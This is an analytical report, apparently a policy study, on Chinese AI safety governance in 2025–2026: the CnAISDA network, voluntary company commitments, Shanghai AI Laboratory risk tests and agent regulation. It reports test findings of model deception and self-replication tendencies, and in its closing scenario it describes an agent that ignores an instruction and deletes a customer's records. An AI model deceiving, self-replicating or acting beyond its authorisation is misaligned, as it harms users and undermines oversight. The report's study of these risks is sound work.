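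Version 3.0 therefore counts as guidance, the second level of uptake, like its predecessor, but it differs in the evidence linking it to danger findings. It uses reported cases to explain why a risk belongs in the text, whereas neither Xi's published speeches up to July 2026 nor TC260's 2024 scenario cited a test or an incident. The cases lack names and dates, but they show that findings about deception, shutdown and escape had entered official guidance. Version 3.0 does not require companies to look for the same behaviour in their own models, or to delay a release if they find it.

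## The China AI Safety and Development Association and company safety commitments

No Chinese rule requires developers to test their models for deception or escape, so this testing depends on institutions and companies that choose to do it. Britain and the United States set up government institutes in 2023 partly to do such testing. China's self-described counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), followed in February 2025. It has no known testing team, but several of its members test models, and it has endorsed a set of voluntary company commitments.

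### What the association is

CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) translates its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". "Network" is more accurate than "Association". The English name also puts safety before development, the reverse of the Chinese order. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, suggest that the organisers wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. The Chinese order may also just follow official habit, since balancing development and security is one of Xi's standard themes.

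The network has eight members: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three laboratories (the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute), and two think tanks under MIIT, the industry ministry. One of the think tanks, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), evaluates models. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), has little connection with AI safety and mostly provides research and support services to government and industry bodies. Singer and colleagues found CCID's membership surprising and thought it might be there to coordinate the network or to represent industrial development interests.

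The network uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number, and several of its best-known figures come from the university. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told WAIC in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, chaired the science ministry's advisory body that asked in 2021 for AI to always remain under human control. Xi used nearly the same words in Shanghai five years later. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the network's main public spokesperson, although its website does not list her. Outside Tsinghua, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has briefed the UN Security Council on the possibility of advanced AI causing human extinction.

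Yao, Xue and Fu have also taken up the subject outside the Paris summit. In July 2025 they signed the "Shanghai Consensus", a statement by Chinese and foreign scientists. They signed as individuals, and CnAISDA did not issue the statement. According to Concordia AI, the consensus says that some current systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. TC260 did not make a similar point in the AI Safety Governance Framework until September 2026.

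The network's relationship with the government is less clear. Fu wrote that it had been "established with government support", and in July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre under the NDRC, the economic planning agency, became the first official to confirm this publicly. Some weeks earlier, Singer and colleagues had guessed that the NDRC might be the network's patron. Huo's appearance is consistent with that guess but does not prove it. DigiChina found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a government office, though the state supervises all its members.

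*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the network still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. The lack of a Chinese-language website suggests that the network may not be meant to supervise Chinese developers.

### Why China built a network

The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute grew out of contacts with foreigners. Chinese scientists signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023, and China joined the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November, where Britain and the United States announced their own institutes. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when the US-based physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject. A month later, the Party's Third Plenum called for a system to oversee AI safety. The plenum did not mention an institute,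 but some people in the field took the call as a sign that the leadership might accept one.

Several groups then tried to become that institute. Organisations opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a national body. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In September, he showed a slide at the UN that described a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly an AI safety institute. He later led the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which does similar work for the city. DigiChina traced another website with the future network's exact Chinese name to September 2024, but experts in Beijing still said that autumn that no official institute had been announced.

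With a network, the government did not have to choose among these bidders. It could give several powerful institutions a place and leave them their own budgets and projects. Canada, France and India had also spread the task over existing organisations, so the design did not look unusual abroad. Singer and colleagues add that the network leaves the Party free to decide later who should have real responsibility for frontier AI. Zeng appears among the network's experts and his academy's institute is a member, but the network does not include the Beijing institute he directs or the Shanghai group founded in July 2024.

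The Carnegie study describes this as competition between institutions and their leading scientists, and does not describe a fight between ministries. It names the CAC, the science ministry and MIIT as the bodies that had shaped AI regulation, and mentions the NDRC as a possible backer. The membership gives a slight hint about the outcome, since two of the eight members are MIIT think tanks and none belongs to the CAC, although the CAC wrote most of the binding rules. The CAC may have lost, or it may have had no interest in a body that would mostly talk to foreigners.

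Time also mattered, because bringing eight existing organisations under one name was much quicker than building a laboratory before the Paris summit. An international network of AI safety institutes had held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members. China was not a member, though some Chinese experts joined individual sessions. China's absence from the network fits Matt Sheehan's account of why officials wanted an institute.

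### Compared with Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, originally the AI Safety Institute, is the usual benchmark. It started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A government body, but not a regulator | Unclear legal status, no known power over developers |
| Access to models before release | By agreement with developers | None known |
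| Published test results | Yes, in its own name | None known, though members publish theirs |

The difference in legal authority is smaller than one might expect, because the British institute is not a regulator. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the safety promises Britain and South Korea obtained from 16 AI companies in 2024 were voluntary. The institute does have its own staff to test models, and it can publish the results. Singer and colleagues cite its tests for biological and cyber capabilities that could help an attacker.

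China has in one respect more legal power than Britain to stop a dangerous model, because the CAC can hold up the filing that a chatbot needs before its public launch. But officials' questions in that process are about content, while the people who know how to test for deception or self-replication work at CnAISDA's member institutions. The Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap". Officials who handle filings could close it without a new law by asking the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT for an opinion on a model and acting on it. There is no public record of such an arrangement.

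### What it has done in its own name

CnAISDA's first product was the initiative it presented in Paris, which contains six proposals. Most concern dialogue, shared standards and help for poorer countries, but two address dangerous AI systems. In these, CnAISDA calls for the world to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", and for scientists and governments to agree on red lines and "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks.

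The Chinese text differs slightly on both points. It has no word for thresholds and calls only for early warning about such systems (进行预警). A threshold is a level set in advance that can be tested for, whereas a warning can be anyone's judgement at the time. On dangerous models, the Chinese is if anything stronger than the English, calling for the means to contain their "distribution" (分发). Read literally, that would cover a developer who posts a dangerous model's weights online. Fu took a friendlier view of open models in an article that same week. Arguing against Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, she granted that open models may be easier to misuse but said their transparency helps people find problems.

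The network's next major public activity was organising a three-hour plenary on development and safety at WAIC in July 2025. Concordia AI reports that it was the conference's first main forum or plenary explicitly about safety. The speakers included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, a vice mayor of Shanghai and the NDRC's Huo. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, gave his warning about weapons misuse there, and it matters more than a professor's would because he heads a body that evaluates models. The plenary's most specific output was a revised set of company commitments.

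A year later, on the evening after Xi's WAIC speech, CnAISDA held a closed-door workshop on frontier safety and critical infrastructure. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), more than 70 people attended, including science officials from foreign embassies and delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India. Yao named misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion" as three categories of risk. The second presumably refers to systems that work for long periods without supervision and drift from what people intended. He presented Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory described a "maturity model" for grading AI safety capability.

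The programme was more technical than in 2025, but members still presented their own institutions' work, and participants still discussed what the "positioning and role" of AI safety institutes should be. The organisers said CnAISDA would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", but did not announce a test, a team or a date.

CnAISDA does not appear to have published a model evaluation or risk report in its own name by the autumn of 2026. Even research that would suit it well has been published under other institutions' names. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests for frontier risks, and Zeng is one of its senior authors. The paper lists his Beijing institute, related Beijing research groups and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as affiliations, but not CnAISDA.

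### What the companies promised

Seventeen Chinese firms endorsed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) on 24 December 2024, before the network was formed. The document contains six promises. MIIT guides the alliance, which works closely with CAICT. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) and MiniMax. ByteDance took part through its cloud company, Volcano Engine.

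At the WAIC plenary in July 2025, CAICT and other CnAISDA members released the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, a new version of the commitments that added a seventh. The technology site IT Home published the text in Chinese and English.

| Subject of the promise | What a signatory undertakes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Name a responsible leader, set "realistic" risk baselines, take "appropriate" measures for open-source releases | Each firm picks its own baseline |
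| Testing | Have specialists attack each model before its release or update, to find weaknesses | The areas named are industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, not weapons or self-replication |
| Data | Guard against poisoned training data and leaks | Dangerous knowledge in the data |
| Infrastructure | Run penetration tests and plan for incidents | A model that breaks out, as opposed to a hacker who breaks in |
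| Transparency | Disclose a model's functions, limits and possible risks | Whether test results must be public |
| Frontier research | Assess and prevent abuse in "frontier fields" and high-risk scenarios | Which fields these are |
| International cooperation (new in 2025) | Share experience and help close gaps in AI skills | How anyone would measure it |

The July 2025 version added abuse to the sixth promise, and CAICT and the press presented it as an addition of frontier risk. But it also dropped the promise's 2024 request that firms study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. Concordia AI noticed that the agents and robots had gone. The word "uncontrollable", which was also removed, was the only thing in the pledges that pointed towards loss of control. Two months later the regulator's text moved in the opposite direction, when the Framework's second version made preventing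 loss of control one of its principles. There is no sign that anyone intended this divergence, and the drafters of the pledges may simply have wanted shorter and more general wording.

The Chinese commitments also lack the red lines in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies from around the world made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Signatories in Seoul promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risk enough. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds much similar and sometimes identical language in the two texts, and thinks Seoul directly inspired the Chinese one. He thinks the red lines were left out because Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, and they might have looked too restrictive.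 The Chinese text covers data and infrastructure security and the precautions for open-source releases in more depth than the Seoul text.

Three Chinese companies have also signed the Seoul commitments, Zhipu in 2024 and 01.AI and MiniMax at the Paris summit. According to Elmgren and colleagues, none of the three had fulfilled them by October 2025, and compliance by companies outside China was patchy.

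### How anyone would know whether they kept their word

According to Concordia AI, CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used in safety tests. It also encouraged them to share how they evaluate risk, and pointed them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which tie precautions to the results of dangerous-capability tests.

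The answers appeared on a new website in July 2025, as short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI judged them "relatively generic", with little detail on what any single company did. CAICT promised to use both disclosure and "test verification" (测试验证) in the next stage. Test verification could be a real check, because the term suggests that somebody other than the developer would run the tests. CAICT did not say what it would test or what would happen to a company that did badly.

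Sources disagree about who has signed the newer text. Elmgren and colleagues write that DeepSeek and other important companies were conspicuously absent from the second round. A reader commenting on their article calls this misleading, saying that the July document was a plan for future work that companies had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original promises. Concordia AI's report fits the reader's account somewhat better, as it describes five firms (Honor, Vivo, ZTE and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin) joining the original 17, which include DeepSeek. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is more clearly absent, since it was in neither group.

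Nobody can enforce these promises, but they could still become rules. Singer points out that working groups of the same alliance drew up recommendations and a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020 that formed the basis for China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the December 2024 text followed that precedent, it would be a draft of future duties. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because the earlier rules dealt with what the public sees, which Beijing already cared about a great deal. A future rule could also borrow only what the pledges contain, and they include no red lines.

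### Who tests Chinese models for dangerous capabilities

The most detailed published tests by a Chinese institution come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute and CnAISDA member. Its director, Zhou Bowen, argued at WAIC in 2024 for a "45-degree law", meaning that safety should advance in step with capability, and proposed yellow and red lines to enforce it. In July 2025 the laboratory and the research group Concordia AI developed these ideas into a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which is separate from TC260's. The framework defines red lines as outcomes that nobody should accept and yellow lines as early signs that a model is nearing one, which should lead the developer to strengthen its precautions.

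Testers classify a model by considering its deployment environment (where people will use it), the threat source (who might do harm with it) and its enabling capability (what it can do). A model that can find software flaws, for example, is less worrying in a laboratory with no network connection than as an agent with internet access that any criminal can rent.

The laboratory then tested 18 advanced Chinese and foreign models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) covers seven risks: cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most models stayed in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models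 reached the yellow zone.

The laboratory's 2025 paper on self-replication, described earlier, sounds much more alarming because more than half of the models tested showed a tendency to replicate themselves. The two results need not conflict, since the paper counted how many models showed this tendency in scenarios designed to provoke it, while the risk report placed models in zones using its own thresholds. A regulator who wanted to write "must not replicate itself" into a standard would have to choose between these test designs, and the choice could determine whether most models pass.

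In February 2026 the laboratory updated its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, to version 1.5. The update concentrates on five of the risks, which do not include biological and chemical weapons or collusion. It adds harder cyberattack scenarios and examines "mis-evolution", in which an agent that adds to its own memory and tools gradually becomes less safe. It also proposes and tests ways to reduce the dangers, which makes it more useful to a developer than a list of failures.

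Elmgren and colleagues saw the 2025 tests as a significant step that brought Chinese work closer to that of the British and American institutes in subjects and methods. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. But Elmgren and colleagues considered Chinese evaluation as a whole far less mature.

CAICT has moved in the same direction more slowly. Its AI Safety Benchmark already included questions on whether a model desired power or was hostile to humanity. But the May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT may therefore have collected data on the questions about power and hostility without publishing them. In late 2025 it published an evaluation of coding models, most of which lacked sufficient safeguards against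 use in cyberattacks, Concordia AI reports. In February 2026 it released a second version of the benchmark, whose frontier safety section covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China. Companies register for CAICT's assessments by invitation, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a developer with a worrying model can choose not to take part.

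CAICT and other members also test for things that foreign institutes would not call safety, such as output that Beijing considers harmful to China's national image. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. The warning is a good reason to check what a given Chinese "safety test" contains, but it does not make a test of self-replication less informative.

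### What the developers publish themselves

Evidence from 2025 suggests that very few leading Chinese developers publish tests for dangerous capabilities, though no published survey seems to give a definite number: the three Chinese signatories of the Seoul text had not met its terms, and the 43 practices on CAICT's website showed little about individual firms. Self-assessment has limits in every country. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which introduces Concordia AI's own monitoring platform, says that developers' reports lack common standards and independent verification. The platform tracks models from 15 developers worldwide for cyber, biological and chemical risks and loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had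 risen severalfold.

Companies had begun to disclose more by 2026. Z.AI and MiniMax had to describe their risks to investors when they went public, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* treats the filings as a new source on how the companies discuss safety. Companies write such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to list every conceivable risk but include few test results.

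Z.AI has gone furthest on paper. Three of its staff worked with Concordia AI to write a guide to managing the risks of open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that developers of open models should act at lower levels of dangerous capability than developers of closed models, because nobody can recall published weights and later safeguards won't contain the risk. If Z.AI applied this rule to its own releases, it would face tighter limits than most of its foreign competitors.

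The guide adds accidents and misuse, including weapons-related misuse, to its list of risks that open release makes worse. It deliberately leaves out loss of control because it finds "no substantial evidence" that open release increases that risk. This is understandable, since open release does not make a model more likely to try to escape. But the guide's point about recall also applies to loss of control, because the developer of an open model that misbehaves cannot shut it down. Tse and colleagues say they will add loss of control if the evidence changes.

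### A diplomatic front or the start of a testing body?

Most of what CnAISDA has done supports the view that it exists for diplomacy. It launched abroad, it describes itself as representing China in talks with foreign institutes, and embassy officials were among the guests at its latest workshop. The timing of its creation also fits, and so does the use that state media make of such efforts: China Daily noted with satisfaction that the International AI Safety Report 2026 had mentioned the commitments of the 17 companies. Elmgren and colleagues recall that many observers expected the Third Plenum's "supervision system" to produce a testing institute, and conclude that China got "more of an engagement platform". (The World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, is a separate diplomatic project.)

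The argument that CnAISDA has influence rests on its members. The Shanghai laboratory and CAICT now test for deception and loss of control, Tsinghua is automating such tests, and AI Safety in China reports that people from the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT lead TC260's working group on AI safety. The same experts can meet foreign evaluators through CnAISDA, try out methods at home and then help write the standards officials use to judge companies. Singer and colleagues expected the network's influence to come through the extra standing it gives its members. They also saw a possible sign of that influence in Xi's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025, though the evidence is mostly the timing of the remarks.

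But the testing would probably exist without the network. CAICT launched its benchmark in 2024, before CnAISDA existed, and the Shanghai laboratory worked with Concordia AI on its risk framework. The association is therefore better described as a diplomatic body, and the hopeful reading applies to its members instead. Diplomatic contact is still useful because experts who have to explain their methods to British or Singaporean colleagues have a reason to use methods those colleagues respect. American sanctions on the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, in place since March 2025, have made such contact scarcer. A report published under CnAISDA's name on an unreleased model would change this assessment.

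On the scale of uptake, the Paris initiative is a statement and the company commitments are guidance, with some follow-up by CAICT but no penalty. The state-backed Shanghai laboratory's yellow-zone results on deception and self-replication are findings of danger, but neither the commitments nor any rule obliged the developers of the tested models to respond. The closest case to a changed decision is Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3, which Concordia AI reported in September 2026. It would count as one if test results led the company to hold back part of the release, but companies also stage releases for commercial reasons.

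## Rules for AI agents and the move towards binding law

Neither the company commitments nor any version of the Framework carries a penalty, but Chinese regulators have begun to prepare rules for AI agents that would carry penalties. Three government bodies issued guidelines on agents in May 2026, and seven weeks later the national standards authority ordered work on a mandatory safety standard, with drafting expected to end around December 2027. Until then, a company whose agent disobeys instructions is liable mainly under data protection laws that do not mention agents.

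### The agent guidelines of May 2026

The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued the guidelines on 8 May, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). They are formally titled "Implementation Opinions", a type of document that gives tasks to officials and does not bind developers. In the English translation reproduced in *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), ten points deal with safety and a longer part promotes uses for agents. The consultancy China Policy counts 19 of these uses in *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, which summarises an analysis by the magazine Caixin. Mistakes could be serious in several, such as dispatching electricity, drawing up treatment plans and helping courts review evidence.

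In an interview that the newsletter Sinocism translated as *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), a CAC official presented the guidelines as a way to carry out the "AI Plus" policy and meet its targets for spreading agents. The official also said that agents' autonomy and extensive permissions had brought risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and 行为失控 ("behavioural loss of control"), but named no incident.

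*China Accelerates AI Agent Governance amid Emerging Security Risks* (2026), an article on the Hunan provincial government's website, describes the effort to govern AI agents as a response to a growing number of vulnerabilities linked to new open-source technologies. This may refer to OpenClaw, the agent that prompted a series of official warnings earlier that year. The CAC official did not give the article's explanation.

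The guidelines mention loss of control in a point about the security of an agent's own software. A Reuters report in The Straits Times translates the phrase as "operational loss of control", while *China's first policy framework for AI agents* uses "operational instability". The same point lists poisoned data, privacy leaks, tampered algorithms and system vulnerabilities, so the phrase more likely refers to an agent that malfunctions, or that an attacker has corrupted, than to one that resists its operators. The guidelines' remedy is research into protective technology, such as access control and attack detection.

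The Straits Times also reports that the guidelines "require" developers to improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. In the Chinese text that Sinocism prints beside its translation, the sentence reads more like a research priority than an order. It has no subject and no word for "must", and it appears in a point about better tools for building agents, in a chapter on the industry's technical foundations. The four abilities are still a sensible list of what an operator needs when an agent goes wrong. Recovery is easy to overlook, but it is needed because stopping an agent does not restore the files it has already deleted.

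The guidelines are firmer on the user's final say. They distinguish decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those that an agent may make by itself. Even when the agent decides by itself, the user should have the right to know and the final say, and the agent should not exceed what the user has authorised. The guidelines do not explain how a user can have the final say on a decision that an agent makes in a fraction of a second. They may mean that the user can reverse it afterwards, which is possible for a calendar entry but often not for a payment.

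This arrangement protects users from their agents but does much less to protect other people, since a user can authorise an agent to attack somebody else's network. The drafters address that danger separately, asking for better security management to stop people using agents for automated attacks, fraud or false information.

### Which verbs oblige and which encourage

The wording of the safety provisions ranges from near-commands to invitations. The quoted verbs in the table are from the English translation.

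| Provision | Verb | Practical force |
|---|---|---|
| The user's right to know and final say; no action beyond what the user authorised | "Ensure" | Firm wording, but no penalty |
| Registration, testing and recall in sensitive sectors | "Determine", "implement" | A task for the CAC and sector regulators, who can turn it into duties |
| Tools to discover, block and recover from improper behaviour | "Develop", "enhance" | A goal for the industry |
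| Mandatory standards in fields such as health care and transport | "Support" | A goal for standards bodies |
| A security assessment system, a registration platform for agents, traceable records of what agents do | "Explore" | No promise that any of these will exist |
| Compliance with standards, joint rules among companies | "Encourage" | Voluntary |

The measures in the second row are the most likely source of binding duties. In sensitive fields and key industries, the CAC and each sector's regulator are to decide where agents may operate and apply measures such as registration, testing and the recall of faulty products. Recall would be new and useful for agents that run on their maker's servers, because the maker can withdraw a faulty version from everyone at once. But the regulators can act only "in accordance with" existing laws and rules, so the guidelines give them no new power.

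For everyday life, entertainment and routine office work, the drafters prefer that companies test themselves, report information and follow the rules of app stores and industry groups. This is reasonable for an agent that books restaurants, but an agent that writes and runs code might also count as an office tool, and its abilities are much closer to those that worry cybersecurity officials.

According to China Policy's summary of his views, Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, thinks the document is meant for governments, public institutions, state-owned enterprises and the major platforms, which need rules for pilots and wider rollout. If he is right, the document's soft wording matters less, because a state-owned hospital group, for example, will usually follow a joint opinion of three central bodies without waiting for a fine, though a private start-up that sells an agent to consumers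 has more freedom to ignore it.

The agencies also had firmer instruments than guidelines. On 10 April, four weeks before the guidelines, the CAC and four other bodies published interim measures on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots. The measures are a departmental rule and took effect on 15 July, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese research centre for industrial cybersecurity. According to China Policy, the office that reviews foreign investment used a binding power a little over two weeks before the guidelines to block a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. The office was concerned with the company's ownership rather than what its agent might do.

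On 1 July, TC260 published advice on assessing, deploying, operating and retiring agents, as the trade association USITO reported in *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. On 9 July, 31 internet companies, including Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and Volcano Engine, signed a voluntary pact on how agents should handle personal information, the digest reports. The CAC also launched an initiative on the global governance of agents that month, but as an international initiative it does not bind Chinese developers.

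### A mandatory standard for agents

The most important step towards binding rules is a planned mandatory national standard, 智能体应用安全基本要求 ("Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications"). The Standardization Administration of China approved it for drafting on 27 June 2026, in *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). Some accounts date the approval to July because the trade press reported it late that month. Most of the other standards in the notice concern machinery.

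The standard's plan number is 20263116-Q-252. The "Q" stands for 强制 (*qiangzhi*, "mandatory"), and 252 is the code for the CAC's Party office, which is in charge of the project. The CAC has entrusted the work to TC260. The named drafters are China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT/CC, the emergency response centre that led the second version of the Framework. None is known chiefly for building frontier models, which may make the standard more independent of the developers, but the people who know most about how agents fail are not yet among the drafters.

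Under China's Standardization Law, the state only encourages companies to adopt recommended standards. Mandatory standards protect health, life, property, national security, the environment and other basic needs, and no one may sell a product or provide a service that fails to meet them. A recommended standard can gain some force through the filing process, but a mandatory one applies whether or not a company has to file. Officials also have less room to accept a different approach when a standard is mandatory.

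Suppose a standard included a rule that an agent must ask for confirmation before deleting a customer's data. If the standard were recommended, a company could leave out this step and argue that its backups were good enough. Under a mandatory standard, the company could not lawfully offer the agent without the step, even if nothing had gone wrong.

A mandatory standard normally relies on other laws for its penalties, including those on product quality and consumer protection. It is unclear how inspectors would apply laws written for goods to an agent whose behaviour changes with each update. When China introduced a mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content in 2025, the CAC and other bodies also issued separate measures setting out who had to do what. Similar measures for agents would answer many of these questions, but the June notice did not mention any.

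The notice gives the standard's title but no summary, so very little is known about its scope. The word "applications" in the title suggests that the standard will cover agents in use. Another issue of the digest, *网信产业动态周报* (2026), describes it as filling a gap in mandatory safety standards for agents in "public services" (公众服务领域), which probably means services offered to the public. The digest compiles material from the web without vouching for it, so this is weak evidence. If it is right, the standard could leave out agents that are not offered to the public, the same gap as in the 2023 rules for generative AI. The digest also calls it the world's first mandatory national standard for agent safety, which is premature because the project has no text yet.

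The drafters have 18 months, until late December 2027, which is the longest period for any of the 29 projects. Companies usually get time to adapt after a mandatory standard comes out, so the duties may not apply until 2028. No draft appeared to be public by early October 2026. The Standardization Administration also ordered an English version, which it did for none of the other projects. This suggests that it wants foreign companies or regulators to read the standard.

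The standard and the guidelines are clearly related, but it is hard to say how. In May the three agencies had supported mandatory standards for health care, transport, media and public safety, while the June project covers agent applications in general. Seven weeks is very short for proposing and approving a new national standard, so the CAC was probably already working on the proposal when it published the guidelines.

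### The emergency plan, the Cybersecurity Law and the AI law

The national emergency plan of early 2025 lists AI safety among the risks to monitor but placed no duty on developers. TC260 has been left to tell them how to prepare for an AI emergency, and its guidelines of September 2025 left out loss of control. The digest reports that on 15 July 2026 TC260 invited organisations to help write a further document on emergency management for AI applications. This will be a "guiding technical document" (指导性技术文件), which has even less force than a recommended standard. Nothing announced so far shows whether it will cover loss of control.

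The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI. It commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing power, and also to improving ethical norms, strengthening risk monitoring and assessment, and supervising safety. AI Safety in China found no new requirement for companies because all these commitments fall on the state. The article does give ministries a statutory provision to cite when they write their own rules.

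The same amendment raised some fines. A network operator that neglects its security duties can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if this causes critical infrastructure to lose its main functions. A power company could face this fine if its badly secured agent brought down the grid, although the fine would be for breaching an ordinary network security duty.

The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law, but its 2025 plan replaced this with a general reference to legislation for the healthy development of AI. China Policy reports that in its 2026 plan, the State Council called for faster progress on such legislation and on laws covering areas such as data, computing power, algorithms and supply chain security. This allows for a single AI law, several narrower ones, or both.

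On 31 July 2026, according to the digest, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi said that the commission would speed up the legislative process for the "Artificial Intelligence Law" (《人工智能法》). Recent plans had not named the law. Jiang said it should balance development with security and offer governance with Chinese characteristics, but he gave no date and did not mention loss of control. At the same briefing he praised Chinese companies for releasing open models with trillions of parameters. A few weeks later Sun Xiaobo of the foreign ministry spoke at the UN of accelerating "research" into legislation, which sounds like an earlier stage. Both descriptions could be accurate, because several ministries must agree on a bill before the legislature sees it.

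| Instrument | Status in early October 2026 | Duty on developers |
|---|---|---|
| National emergency plan | In force since early 2025 | None |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | In force since 1 January 2026 | None |
| Agent guidelines | Issued on 8 May 2026 | None with a penalty |
| Mandatory agent standard | Approved on 27 June 2026; drafting due to end in December 2027; no public draft found | Yes, once in force |
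| AI law | NDRC promised faster work on 31 July 2026; no official draft found | Unknown |

### When an agent deletes a customer's records

Suppose an online furniture shop builds an agent on another company's model and uses it to tidy its customer database. An employee tells the agent to merge duplicate accounts and to delete nothing. The agent classifies one customer's account as a faulty copy and erases her address, orders and sofa warranty.

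The agent has exceeded its authorisation, which should not happen under the May guidelines. An official could point this out to the shop, but the guidelines do not require the shop to report the deletion and set no fine for it. TC260's July advice may help the shop prevent a second deletion, but it does not create a penalty either.

Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which is binding, applies when personal information is leaked, altered or lost, whatever the cause. The shop decides why and how to use the data, so it must take remedial measures at once and notify both the customer and the authority responsible for personal information, usually the local cyberspace office. The notice must state what data was affected, the cause, the possible harm, what the shop has done about it and how to reach the shop. If the shop restores the records from a backup before the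 customer suffers any harm, it does not have to tell her unless the authority orders it to.

Officials can respond to a breach of the law by ordering corrections, issuing a warning and confiscating illegal gains. A shop that refuses to make corrections faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases the limit is 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover, and officials can suspend the business. One customer's lost warranty would be unlikely to lead to more than a correction order or a warning. The customer can also claim compensation for her losses, and the shop has to prove that it was not at fault. The shop would have a better case if it had told the agent not to delete anything, but not if it had given the agent permission to delete records that it only needed to merge.

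If the agent had wiped the whole database, the CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, could apply too. They cover damage from software faults as well as attacks. A company that does not run critical infrastructure must report a sufficiently severe incident to the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. If the lost files were business records with no personal information, the relevant law for the shop would be the Data Security Law, which also requires companies to report to the authorities and notify users.

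In all these cases the law applies because data was lost. The shop must state the cause, so a careful report would mention that the agent ignored an instruction, but nobody has to find out why it did so or whether it would do it again. The company that made the model has no duty to report unless it also handles the shop's data, and then its main duty is to help the shop. If the same model deleted records at ten shops in ten provinces, ten local offices might each receive a report of a small data loss without noticing a pattern. The May guidelines touch on this problem by proposing to "explore" an early-warning system for the software and services that agents depend on. Such a system would help only if it collected reports about models' behaviour.

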